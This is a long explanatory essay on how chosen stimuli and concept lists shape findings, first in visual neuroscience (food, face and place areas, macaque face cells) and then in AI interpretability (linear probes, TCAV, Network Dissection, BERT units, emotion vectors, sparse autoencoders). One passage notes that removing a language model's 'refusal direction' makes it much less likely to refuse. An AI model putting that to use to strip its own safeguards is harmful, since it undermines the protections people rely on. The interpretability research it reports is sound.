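Food tends to be warm-coloured, rounded and rich in texture, so the team tested whether the component was responding to those properties instead. After they accounted for colour, curvature and texture, the component's correlation with food was still 0.58. After they accounted for food, its correlation with a measure of warm colour was only 0.16. The component also responded more to cool-coloured food than to warm-coloured pictures without food. When the team paired each food picture with another picture that an image-recognition network represented very similarly, the food picture still produced the stronger response.

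They also trained a digital twin of the component, whose predictions for new people and pictures correlated at 0.83 with the measured responses. Of 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, the 1,000 with the strongest predicted responses all contained food, even when the team converted them to greyscale. The twin also predicted a stronger response to food in the 1999 pairs. These results are predictions, but when Fang, Khosla and Kanwisher scanned six new people for *Reassessing the Food Selective Component in Human Visual Cortex* (2024), the component did respond more to food than to other pictures, and its responses were very similar in greyscale.

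Colour is still relevant, since the component was strongest in roughly the same parts of the cortex that responded to saturated colours in pictures without food, with a correlation of about 0.4. Khosla and colleagues suggest that colour is especially useful for recognising food. They quote a patient who had lost colour vision through brain damage and could tell peas from bananas by size and shape, but said that an omelette looked like a piece of meat. *Representational structure of perceived food attributes in human occipitotemporal cortex* still lists visual features such as colour among the competing explanations.

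Two other teams also reported food selectivity. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Selectivity for food in human ventral visual cortex*, identified two food-selective regions, and Pennock and colleagues published a similar finding the same year. Both teams examined voxels directly, so food selectivity doesn't depend on the factorisation. But they used the same dataset as Khosla's team, the Natural Scenes Dataset, so their agreement is little evidence that other photographs would give the same result. Khosla's team addressed this by finding a food component in four people from a separate dataset, BOLD5000.

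### Looking for a picture that breaks the label

The label "face area" would be in doubt if something other than a face activated the region most strongly. In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021), Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues searched for such exceptions in the face, body and place areas. They scanned four people for about ten hours each, showing them each of 185 varied pictures at least 20 times. They then built a model of each region from the internal activity of an image-recognition network.

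They compared the models with professors who had published extensively on these regions, and with untrained volunteers who ranked the pictures by how well they represented each region's category. Each score is the average correlation with the measured responses:

| | All pictures | Within one category |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Professors | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Volunteers | 0.64 | 0.12 |

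The category explains a lot about a region's response, since even the volunteers made fairly good predictions with it. But the response also varies from face to face and from object to object, and the models predicted some of that variation better than the experts did.

The team ran 3,450,194 images through the models and inspected the 5,000 with the strongest predicted response for each region. All of them belonged to the expected category, as did a sample of 200 from each region's top 100,000. The face model's top 5,000 still all contained faces after the team removed a database made up entirely of faces, which might have displaced other images from the top ranks. The place model passed the corresponding test.

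The way researchers had defined the regions did not guarantee this result. As a control, Ratan Murty and colleagues applied a similar localiser to AlexNet, picked out the units that responded more to faces than to bodies, scenes and objects, and modelled those units with the same 185 pictures. This time, 85% of the top images were not faces. The same kind of contrast had therefore correctly identified a face-preferring region in the brain but produced a misleading label for units in an artificial network.

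The search could still have missed an exception. The team planned to scan people looking at any top image from the wrong category, but found none, so all the results for the millions of images are predictions. Networks trained on photographs often do badly with line drawings, and the search would miss a drawing if the model underestimated the response to it. The search also tested only the strongest responses, so it doesn't contradict the smooth decline that Ritchie and colleagues found.

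### How face cells respond to other objects

A scan can't show what individual neurons are doing, but researchers can record from single neurons in macaques, including face cells, which respond more to faces than to other objects. In 2023, Vinken and colleagues examined how these cells respond to non-face objects. A face cell might respond weakly to both a clock and a shoe, but more to the clock. The researchers argued that such differences reflect the same visual features that make the cell respond to faces, and that the cell is therefore tuned to those features rather than to the category.

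In the usual version of this idea, a cell's response is

$$r = c \cdot f$$

where $f$ is a list of an image's features, taken from an image-recognition network, and $c$ gives the cell's weight for each feature. If the cell uses a single code for everything, researchers should get the same weights whether they calculate them from faces or from other objects.

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested this in three macaques with more than 1,000 faces and 1,392 other objects. When they averaged each response over time, the weights calculated from faces were unrelated to those calculated from objects. The object weights consistently favoured face-like features, while the face weights varied widely from cell to cell.

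The average hid a change in the weights for faces, so the single code's failure is less clear than it looks. Between about 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the two sets of weights were similar. Then the weights for faces changed within 20 milliseconds, while those for other objects stayed the same. In the first of the two face-selective patches studied, 62% of the cells reversed their preference for faces along the two main dimensions. Vinken's account therefore fits the early response to faces and the whole response to other objects, but not the later response to faces.

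A fixed tuning curve with a hump could explain part of this, because most objects might lie on one slope and most faces on the other, but it can't explain why the slope for faces reversed during the response. Shi and colleagues believe the cells first detect that a face is present and then distinguish it from other faces. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), the psychologist Johannes Fahrenfort says the switch could also reflect a change in how the animal organises or consciously experiences the picture.

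Other experiments show that face cells don't quite follow the human category. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, cells in two macaques responded to parts of a scene where a body indicated a face should be, even when something else was there. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* compared responses to ordinary objects and to objects in which people sometimes see a face. Among images that people had rated equally face-like, face cells still responded slightly more to the illusory faces.

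*Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (Khosla and Wehbe, 2026) describes networks trained to predict human voxel activity from pictures, without category labels. Some units became detectors for faces or words. Most of this selectivity remained when the training pictures left out the category a region preferred, so the preference could be predicted from the region's responses to other things. That fits the idea that general visual features produce the selectivity. It also means the preference for faces can be real and predictable even if no part of the system represents "face" as a separate category.

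### The photographs, the number of components and the names

The categories a data-driven analysis can find depend on the pictures it uses. *Talking to the Brain* notes that the roughly 73,000 photographs in the Natural Scenes Dataset came from a collection covering 80 common kinds of object. To check whether any well-represented category would produce a component, Khosla and colleagues repeated their analysis with equal numbers of pictures of faces, food, airplanes, clocks, horses, elephants, giraffes, trucks and motorcycles. Only faces and food produced strongly selective components. This is convincing evidence that food didn't stand out merely because it was common.

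Natural photographs also make it hard to tell which property matters, because many properties occur together. *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models* compares three explanations for responses in scene-selective areas: the image's pattern of coarse and fine detail, the distance to objects, and the categories of objects in the scene. The category model predicted responses slightly better, but the three models mostly explained the same variation, so the researchers couldn't rule any of them out.

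The number of components is another choice. Khosla's criterion balances fit against complexity, which is more objective than choosing the number that is easiest to interpret, as Jonas and Kording did. But each extra component adds one number for every picture and one for every voxel, or almost 20,000 in the largest case, so a population that responds to only a few pictures in a small patch of cortex might not improve the fit enough to justify its own component. Requiring components to be consistent between people then reduced about 20 to five, and some of those removed may have been real but specific to one person. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex* (van Dyck, Hebart and Dobs, 2026) applied a decomposition within the face, body and scene areas and found several interpretable dimensions in each, including distinctions within a category.

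Finally, researchers have to name the components, as they do with the features from sparse autoencoders. "Food" accurately describes the top pictures, but *Graspable foods and tools elicit similar responses in visual cortex* proposes that the cortex responds to food as something we pick up. The three studies of the Natural Scenes Dataset didn't report selectivity for tools, although the photographs include scissors and utensils. Khosla's test with nine categories can't distinguish between these interpretations, because it included no tools and few things that people would normally pick up. The participants did the same memory task throughout, and Ritchie and colleagues warn that the responses might change if people had a different goal, such as reaching for the object.

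The name "food" may also be too broad. When Fang and colleagues showed their six participants food and other objects cut out on a white background, the food component did not respond more to the food. It did respond more to food in pictures of tabletops and similar surfaces within reach, but the difference was smaller than for the original photographs. Fang and colleagues suggest that the selectivity depends on the surroundings. The macaque scans in *Cross-Species and Cross-Modality Studies of Food-Specific Brain Regions* suggest otherwise, since patches of IT responded to food both in natural photographs and in pictures of single objects. Whichever is right for people, Fang and colleagues revealed the problem with a few simple pictures designed to test the name, after thousands of natural photographs had failed to.

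## What chosen concepts and datasets do to probes of artificial networks

Researchers who study artificial networks can test whether a name such as "food" fits much more easily than brain-imaging researchers can, because they can present any input and record every unit without noise. But they still have to choose the inputs and the names. The truck unit that looked like a car unit was a deliberate demonstration, but routine interpretability methods have produced similar mistakes.

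### Three methods that start from a list

A linear concept probe usually applies the logistic function to its weighted sum of the activations $h$, which gives the probability that the concept is present:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The probability is 0.5 when the sum $w \cdot h + b$ is 0, and 0.88 when it is 2. Moving the activations along the probe's direction, $w$, raises the probability fastest.

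A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the network uses the concept, so *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way to test whether it does, called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an image network uses stripes to recognise zebras. The analyst collects photographs of striped things (30 can be enough) and some random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for the two sets at one layer. The concept activation vector $v$ is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

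The next step is to calculate, for each photograph $x$ of a zebra, how the network's zebra output would change if the activations moved slightly along $v$:

$$S(x) = \nabla g(f(x)) \cdot v$$

$f(x)$ stands for the activations and $g$ for the rest of the network, up to the zebra output. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photographs for which this number is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of zebra photographs with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of zebra photographs}}$$

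If the gradient for one photograph is $(2, -1)$ and $v$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$, then $S = 1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$, and the photograph counts towards the score. It would count just as much if $S$ were 0.0004. A score of 0.9 therefore means that stripes raise the output for nine in ten zebra photographs, perhaps only by a tiny amount.

Even a random set of photographs produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and accept a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This filters out vectors that arise by chance, but it doesn't separate the concept from another property that accompanies it in the chosen examples. If every striped object in the collection is also furry, the vector is likely to include fur in every run. The team also showed that vectors pick up such associations. When they sorted pictures of stripes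 by similarity to a vector for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes.

Network Dissection works the other way round, starting with a unit and looking for its name. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, put together a dataset called Broden, which covers about 1,200 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For most of them, people had outlined the region of each image that shows the concept. The method finds the activation level that a unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all image locations, and marks the regions above that level. It then compares the marked regions with the outlines for each concept:

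$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area in both the marked regions and the outlines}}{\text{area in either}}$$

A unit counts as a detector for a concept if its intersection over union (IoU) score for that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts qualify, the unit gets the name of the one with the highest score.

The threshold is only 0.04 because even a unit that responds only to one concept can score low. If sky fills 10% of the image area, a unit that responds only to sky can mark at most a twentieth of the sky, so its score cannot exceed about 0.05.

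### When the right concept is missing

Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept that Broden lacks. They saw this in the first layer of AlexNet, because Broden had few suitable names for simple colours and textures. Human raters accepted 37% of the method's names there, compared with 82% of names written by people. In the last layer tested, they accepted 71% and 91%, respectively.

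A unit may also score well enough to get the wrong name. The method called one unit "crosswalk", while a person had described it as responding to horizontal lines. Suppose the person was right, and the unit's marked regions cover 10,000 pixels. With invented areas, the scores might be:

| Concept | On the list? | Outlined pixels | Pixels in both | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal lines | No | 12,000 | 9,000 | 0.69 |
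| Crosswalk | Yes | 5,000 | 1,000 | 0.071 |
| Blind | Yes | 8,000 | 800 | 0.047 |
| Staircase | Yes | 9,000 | 700 | 0.038 |

The method would name the unit "crosswalk" even though 90% of the area it marks lies outside crosswalks. When a unit and a concept cover equal areas, an overlap of one thirteenth of either area is enough to reach 0.04.

A researcher could catch this mistake by comparing each score with the highest score possible for areas of that size. The highest possible score for the crosswalk is 5,000/10,000, or 0.5, so 0.071 is a poor match, but 0.045 would be excellent for the sky unit. Listing the concepts with the next-highest scores would also help, because crosswalks and blinds both have horizontal lines.

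### Two probe datasets for the same network

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of images matters. They took one network, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, and analysed it with two parts of the Broden dataset, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

They used Network Dissection to name 123 units with each dataset, and 60 of the units got very different names. Some examples, with their scores:

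| Unit | Name from ADE20k | Name from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant (0.082) | Potted plant (0.194) |
| 435 | Runway (0.071) | Airplane (0.189) |
| 239 | Pool table (0.069) | Horse (0.171) |
| 257 | Tent (0.042) | Bus (0.279) |
| 446 | Pool table (0.193) | TV (0.086) |

All of these scores clear the threshold. When the team checked whether a unit responded to both concepts, such as pool tables and horses, the concept from the other dataset usually scored below 0.04. Still, about half the units kept the same or a similar name, so the method is far from arbitrary.

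The concept vectors agreed much less. The team learned one vector from each dataset for each of 32 reasonably common concepts. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUC of 92% for ADE20k and 88% for Pascal. (AUC is the chance that a random picture with the concept scores higher than a random picture without it, so guessing gives 50%.) But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

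Two vectors can both be accurate and still point in different directions. Imagine a layer with two units, one active for dogs and one for grass. In the first dataset, all the dogs are on grass and nothing else is. The average activations with and without dogs then differ by $(1, 1)$. In the second, the dogs are indoors and all the other pictures show grass, so the difference is $(1, -1)$. Each vector identifies every dog in its own dataset, yet they are at right angles:

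$$(1, 1) \cdot (1, -1) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

The first vector is useless on the second dataset, where it gives a dog indoors and an empty lawn the same score. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that similar differences between datasets explain their result. For example, dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's.

Small samples may account for some of the disagreement. A concept that appears in 1% of the images has only about 300 examples in the two datasets together. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) found that a direction in a language model can classify well with far fewer examples than it needs to become stable. They learned directions from stories that did or did not show a concept. With eight stories of each kind, the median AUC was 81 to 93%, but two directions learned from separate stories had a similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With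 128 of each kind, the similarity rose above 0.9.

The choice of dataset affects the explanations people receive. Ramaswamy's team also explained the network's predictions with a simpler method that uses correlations between concepts and outputs. The main concepts for a hockey arena were a grandstand, a goal, an ice rink and a scoreboard with ADE20k, but a plaything and a road with Pascal.

The team recommends a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. This is close to the argument for natural stimuli in vision research and has the same weakness, because such a dataset reveals little about how the network handles unusual inputs. A longer list of concepts would leave fewer gaps, but people find long lists hard to use. In a study of 125 people, participants recognised 72% of the concepts in an image when the explanation used eight concepts and 57% when it used 32, and most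 wanted explanations with no more than 32.

### Units in BERT

Text collections can mislead in the same way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. They looked for patterns shared by the ten sentences that most activated a unit.

The sentences that most strongly activated unit 221 in the last layer differed between datasets. Those from the question-and-answer site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with the date of an event, and those from a collection of novels described people pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had used just one of these datasets could have given the unit a clear and convincing name.

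Annotators, who did not know which sentences were top-ranked and which were random, agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sets and 14% of the random ones. The 25 units they examined had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore likely to be neighbours with something in common, even if the direction has no particular meaning. Consistent with this explanation, random directions produced patterns 82% of the time, about as often as real units.

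Bau and colleagues had found the opposite in an image network. When they randomly mixed the units of one AlexNet layer, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Both the networks and the tests are very different. In Network Dissection, a unit counts as a detector only if it matches a listed concept above a fixed threshold, whereas a person looking at ten sentences can accept any similarity.

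Some meanings in BERT did carry over from one text collection to the other. In 27% of word–unit pairs in the novels and 23% in the Wikipedia passages, the word became steadily more or less common as the unit's activation rose. The trend had the same direction in both collections for 5.9% of pairs, roughly twice the 3.1% expected if the collections were unrelated.

Researchers have since built directions from varied examples, and these directions work across many kinds of text. Scherbakov and colleagues chose 1,036 pairs of opposites related to AI safety, such as honesty and deception, and had two language models write about two million stories in five languages and ten genres. They computed each pair's direction by subtracting the average activation for one side from the average for the other. Directions computed without one language or genre, or from only one model's stories, still classified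 the remaining stories with a median AUC above 99%.

Scherbakov's team also tested the directions on real conversations and web pages, in models from three families. Another language model checked the highest-scoring passages and found at least one genuine example for every pair, and at least 16 for nearly all of them. This is good evidence that the directions aren't specific to invented stories. But the check covered only high-scoring passages, so it doesn't show how many examples the directions missed. The results also don't support the interpretations of unit 221, because Bolukbasi's team was trying to interpret existing units rather than building directions to fit chosen concepts.

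### Accurate probes that miss their concept

A probe can be accurate because it has learned something that usually accompanies the concept. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how much probes can rely on such associations, using the image-recognition network ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object from the Broden dataset.

For each object, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 images that contained it and 50 that didn't. They then ran the probe on more images without the object and collected 50 that it wrongly accepted. A second probe learned to separate these mistakes from ordinary images without the object. It had never seen, say, a car, but when they tested it on cars it did almost as well:

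| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary probe | 81% |
| Probe trained without the object | 74% |
| Guessing | 50% |

The two probes' directions had an average similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44.

The second probe still depended indirectly on examples of cars, because the team chose its training images using the first probe, which had learned from real cars. Choosing images that score highly along the first probe's direction also makes the second probe's direction more like the first's. The experiment shows convincingly that a probe can reach 74% accuracy without examples of the concept in its training images, but it doesn't show that correlated properties account for the same share of the ordinary probe's accuracy.

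More direct evidence comes from pictures of what the probes respond to. The ordinary car probe responded to roads and vegetation as well as to cars. The building probe often relied on the upper corners of the image, perhaps to detect sky. Both probes made the same kind of error as mistaking the texture of forceps for pain.

The probes did learn something about their concepts. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated TCAV scores for "dog" across the network's 1,000 output classes, dog breeds scored about 0.7 and most other classes about 0.5. The team also improved the probes. Training them on outlines of the object shifted the car probe from roads to shiny metal. Giving each feature the same weight wherever it appeared in the image made the building probe much less likely to rely on a corner.

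*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how correlations between concepts affect linear probes. The researchers generated 382,459 sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject to control how often two concepts occurred together. The probes worked about equally well until the correlation in the training sentences reached 0.5, and then got worse. That fits the formula for correlated stimuli, in which a correlation of 0.5 makes the variance of an estimate only 1.3 times larger. Researchers can tolerate moderate correlations if they have hundreds of thousands of examples, but Lysnæs-Larsen's probes had only 100 each.

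### Directions for 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied a list of human concepts to Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories about each. For each emotion $e$, they averaged the model's activations over its stories to get $m_e$, then subtracted the average for all the emotions:

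$$v_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{j=1}^{171} m_j$$

The resulting vectors sometimes reacted to things unrelated to emotion. The team reduced this by removing the directions that varied most in emotionally neutral text, but thought some confounds probably remained.

The vectors track more than emotional vocabulary. When the team changed only the number of milligrams in a user's message about taking a painkiller, the vectors' activity changed as the dose became dangerous. They also affect behaviour. The team asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and rated each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, enough to turn an even choice into a 77% preference. The "hostile" vector lowered ratings by 303 points.

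But the list limits what this study can reveal about how the model organises its activity. The method always gives one vector per word, even if the model represents anger in several ways or uses a single representation for both "calm" and "relaxed". *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that such consistent, discrete representations fit poorly with the variable patterns of brain activity in human emotion. But the consistency may come from the method, since averaging 1,200 stories would produce a single vector however much the underlying activity varied.

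Subtracting the average also removes whatever all 171 emotions have in common. If every emotional story activates something like "this matters to the character", it cancels out. Adding or removing emotion words also changes the average, which changes every other vector.

Finally, a state that affects the model's behaviour gets no vector if no word on the list names it. Sofroniew and colleagues say that they could have extracted many other concepts in the same way, such as hunger, and that emotions have no special status. Their experiments support the claim that emotion vectors influence the model, but can't show that these vectors are the most important influences, or that "desperate" best describes what the vector with that label does.

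Scherbakov's team built on this method and made it cheap to add pairs of opposites to the list, at about 48 cents each, though someone still has to write a one-sentence description of each pair. The choice of opposite also matters, because contrasting honesty with deception can give a different direction from contrasting it with, say, tact.

### What sparse autoencoders learn from their training text

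A sparse autoencoder needs no list. It turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, most of them zero, and uses these to build a copy of the activations, $\hat{h}$. In one common version, training minimises

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

The first term measures the error in the copy. The second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

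The training text affects which features are learned, even though nobody supplies the concepts, because features go to whatever reduces the error most in that text. Suppose a feature for one concept would reduce the error by 10 each time the concept appears, but the concept appears in only one token in 100,000. The average reduction is 0.0001 per token. A feature that reduces the error by only 1, but does so once in every 1,000 tokens, reduces the average error ten times as much. With a limited number of features, the rare concept may not get one.

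Kissane and colleagues, in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, found this with refusal, a concept that matters for safety. They trained two sparse autoencoders on the same small chat model, with identical settings and 32,768 features each. One used text from the Pile, a large general collection, and the other used real conversations with chatbots. The researchers tested whether each autoencoder could find the "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average activations for harmful and harmless instructions. Removing this direction makes the model much less likely to refuse.

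A single feature from the chat-trained autoencoder approximated the refusal direction better than a combination of 32 features from the Pile-trained one. The usual quality scores barely reflected this large difference. On chat text, the chat-trained autoencoder explained 81% of the variance in the activations, and the Pile-trained one explained 75%.

The autoencoders' training text even mattered more than the choice of model. Kissane's team also trained autoencoders on the base model, which had not yet been trained to chat. With chat text, these autoencoders reconstructed the refusal direction better than those trained on the chat model with general text.

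Kissane and colleagues tested one small model and trained each autoencoder only once, which matters because the outcome depends partly on chance. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that in one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared just 30% of them, although they differed only in their random starting values. But in Kissane's experiment, the autoencoders trained on chat text did better with both versions of the model, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

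Mueller and colleagues seem to disagree, since their autoencoders trained on specially written sentences found tense, voice, sentiment and subject about as well as ones trained on large general collections of text. The two results are compatible if the effect of the training data depends on how common a concept is. Almost every English sentence has a tense, whereas few web pages contain a harmful request to a chatbot.

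Even when an autoencoder finds a suitable feature, that feature may not work on every kind of data. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* looked for features that indicate whether a question can be answered. Probes did better than these features within one kind of data, and the features transferred inconsistently to other kinds.

### Naming the features

The features have no names, and there are usually far too many for people to inspect, so researchers show a language model some passages that activate a feature and ask it what the passages have in common. This closely resembles what Bolukbasi's annotators did with BERT, so a feature's name can depend on the collection the passages come from.

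In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested features from publicly available autoencoders for Llama 3.1. They reproduced the basic finding that features can have recognisable meanings and can change what the model writes. But related features were hard to tell apart, and the effect of strengthening a feature varied with the layer, the context and how much it was strengthened.

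A second language model often grades the names given to features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that no one has a correct answer to check these grades against. Its system collects names from three language models and scores from three measures, then directs human experts to the doubtful cases. The experts sort the failures by cause. A name may miss a shared spelling pattern or a shared context, or the feature itself may respond to unrelated things. Agreement between the three models is useful, but the paper acknowledges that the models may share biases. Even a name that fits every passage shown may not fit text outside the collection.

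Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, argue that critics have judged sparse autoencoders on the wrong kind of task. In one evaluation, with 113 classification tasks, using autoencoder features gave no improvement over probing the activations directly. In another, with 500 concepts, several simple methods outperformed autoencoders. In both, the researchers knew beforehand which concept they were looking for. Peng and colleagues think autoencoders are better for suggesting candidate concepts, for instance when someone wants to know what makes readers click on a headline and has no theory.

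The first half of this argument makes sense because an autoencoder's copy of the activations loses some of their information, which a probe on the original activations can still use. Mueller's results are consistent with this, since probes found known concepts better than autoencoders did until the correlation between concepts reached about 0.9. The second half needs a qualification, because an autoencoder is unlikely to discover a concept that rarely appears in its training text. Someone who relied on the autoencoder trained on the Pile, for example, would have found little sign of a clear refusal feature.

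### Concepts without a word

All these methods produce a name in ordinary language, which may be a limitation. Been Kim, who helped develop TCAV, later took up this problem in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025). The three researchers assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so some machine concepts have no human word and others only roughly match existing words. They propose inventing new words.

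Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a chess program that plays better than any person, and taught them to four top grandmasters. Earlier researchers had searched AlphaZero for familiar concepts, such as king safety, and found them. That search could not have found the concepts the grandmasters had to learn.

A new word can also discourage people from assuming that a network's concept matches the human one. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept sentiment$_M$, with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

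Some might object that existing words are enough if we use more of them. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description may be possible, but reply that it is too cumbersome to use and combine with other ideas. They are probably right about conversation, but a paragraph can work well for identifying what a unit responds to, as Lad and colleagues found when they described V4 neurons in ordinary English.

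Even when researchers invent a word, what a model learns it to mean depends on the examples they choose. To demonstrate their idea, Hewitt and colleagues used examples of preferred responses to teach a language model new words for the length and variety of its answers.

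## How far the comparison between brains and artificial networks holds

When Hewitt and colleagues taught a model new words, they still had to choose the examples that gave the words their meaning. The argument for treating this as a familiar problem from neuroscience has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A tuning result depends on the stimulus set, and by itself doesn't show how the neuron responds to other kinds of stimuli.
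2. A concept probe is the same kind of experiment, with labelled examples in place of stimuli.
3. A probe result therefore depends on the chosen concept and examples, and by itself doesn't show what else the network represents or how the probe will do on other data.

### Is a probe like a tuning curve?

The premise about tuning is well supported, but it doesn't mean that results from narrow stimulus sets are usually wrong. For example, researchers found orientation tuning again when they used evolved pictures and photographs.

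The comparison between probes and tuning curves needs more care. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) pairs probes with decoding rather than tuning in its table of parallel methods. A tuning curve is a simple encoding model, so it predicts in the opposite direction, from features to activity. Interpretability researchers use few encoding models, as He and colleagues point out.

This matters because a probe can be very accurate even when its concept accounts for little of the activity. Suppose that a layer has 100 units that vary independently, each with a variance of 1. A concept raises one unit by 2 when it is present and lowers it by 2 when it is absent. If half the inputs contain the concept, a probe that checks whether this unit is above zero will be right about 98% of the time. But the concept adds only 4 to the total variance, so its share is

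$$\frac{4}{100 + 4} \approx 4\%$$

An encoding model would reveal that the other 96% is unexplained, while the probe's accuracy gives no hint of it.

The choice of examples can mislead researchers who probe artificial networks. This follows from how they train probes and doesn't depend on premises about neurons. A probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples, so two vectors for the same concept can be almost at right angles if they come from different photo collections. Neuroscience adds a long record of particular mistakes and of how people discovered them.

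The history of misleading stimulus choices in neuroscience can't show how common the same mistakes are in artificial networks. Ratan Murty and colleagues used similar contrasts on both, and the label "face" was reliable for brain regions but misleading for AlexNet's units.

### What complete recordings can fix

Interpretability researchers have some large advantages. *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration* (2026) describes artificial networks as fully observable and fully malleable, so researchers can examine every unit and connection and change any of them. For some models, they can also search the training data. These advantages prevent some of neuroscience's errors but not others:

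| Error | Does recording every unit prevent it? |
|---|---|
| Overlooking quiet neurons | Yes |
| Mistaking shared input for a connection | Yes, if the inputs are recorded too |
| Leaving out the best stimulus or the right concept | No |
| Confusing two properties that always occur together | No |
| Mistaking a simple task for a simple network | No |
| Overlooking a weak but important signal | No |

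Shared input can make two unconnected neurons look connected. *Efficient "Shotgun" Inference of Neural Connectivity from Highly Sub-sampled Activity Data* reports simulations in which a scheme for observing small parts of a network greatly reduced this bias. Removing it completely would require recording all the neurons and all the network's inputs together. Unrecorded activity can also distort tuning estimates. According to *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning*, the distortion is worse when neurons are strongly coupled. Researchers don't have to infer the connections in an artificial network, because they can read the weights directly.

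Gao and colleagues derived a limit on dimensionality that depends partly on the number of recorded neurons and partly on the task. Recording every unit in an artificial network removes only the first constraint, so a language model that answers only addition problems may still show low-dimensional activity.

Exact interventions help a great deal in testing whether a network uses some piece of information, but their results can still be hard to interpret. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare two ways of disabling an area that zebra finches use for song. Briefly silencing the area disrupts singing at once, while destroying it causes problems from which the birds recover. The brief silencing also disturbs the circuits that receive signals from the area, so it doesn't isolate what the area itself does. Similarly, when researchers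 remove an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, from a language model, later components can partly make up for the loss, by amounts that vary with the input.

The last error in the table is less familiar. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a small network that learned to report two features of a string of ones and zeros. One was easy, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs could detect it, and the other was hard and highly nonlinear. The network reported both without error on new inputs. In its last layer before the output, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%.

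The researchers could observe the whole network, but standard analyses still overrepresented the easy feature. The largest principal components separated inputs by the easy feature and showed no clear effect of the hard one. Even units that carried information about the hard feature tended to respond more to the easy one. A common similarity measure made the network look much like one trained only on the easy feature and very unlike one trained only on the hard feature.

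This is partly because networks tend to learn easy features earlier, and the features they learn first take up more of the variance. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed. There are also more ways to represent a nonlinear feature than a linear one, which spreads its variance over more dimensions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reported the original experiments, suggests that if brains have the same bias, explaining most of the variance in their activity may not be much of an achievement.

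This example also supports choosing concepts in advance, because a data-driven method can miss a feature that a well-chosen probe would find, even with complete recordings. The network's output step is itself a linear classifier that reads the hard feature from the last layer, so a linear probe trained with the right label could find it easily. A sparse autoencoder might miss it, because representing features that explain little variance does little to reduce the autoencoder's error.

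Could researchers avoid the remaining errors by testing every possible input? They can test far more than an animal could ever see, but nowhere near all of them. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of texts only ten tokens long is

$$(10^5)^{10} = 10^{50}$$

Someone still has to choose which texts to try.

### Features, units and words

Artificial networks are harder to study than brains in at least two ways. The features they use may not correspond to single units, and researchers can't easily vary one property of a text without changing others.

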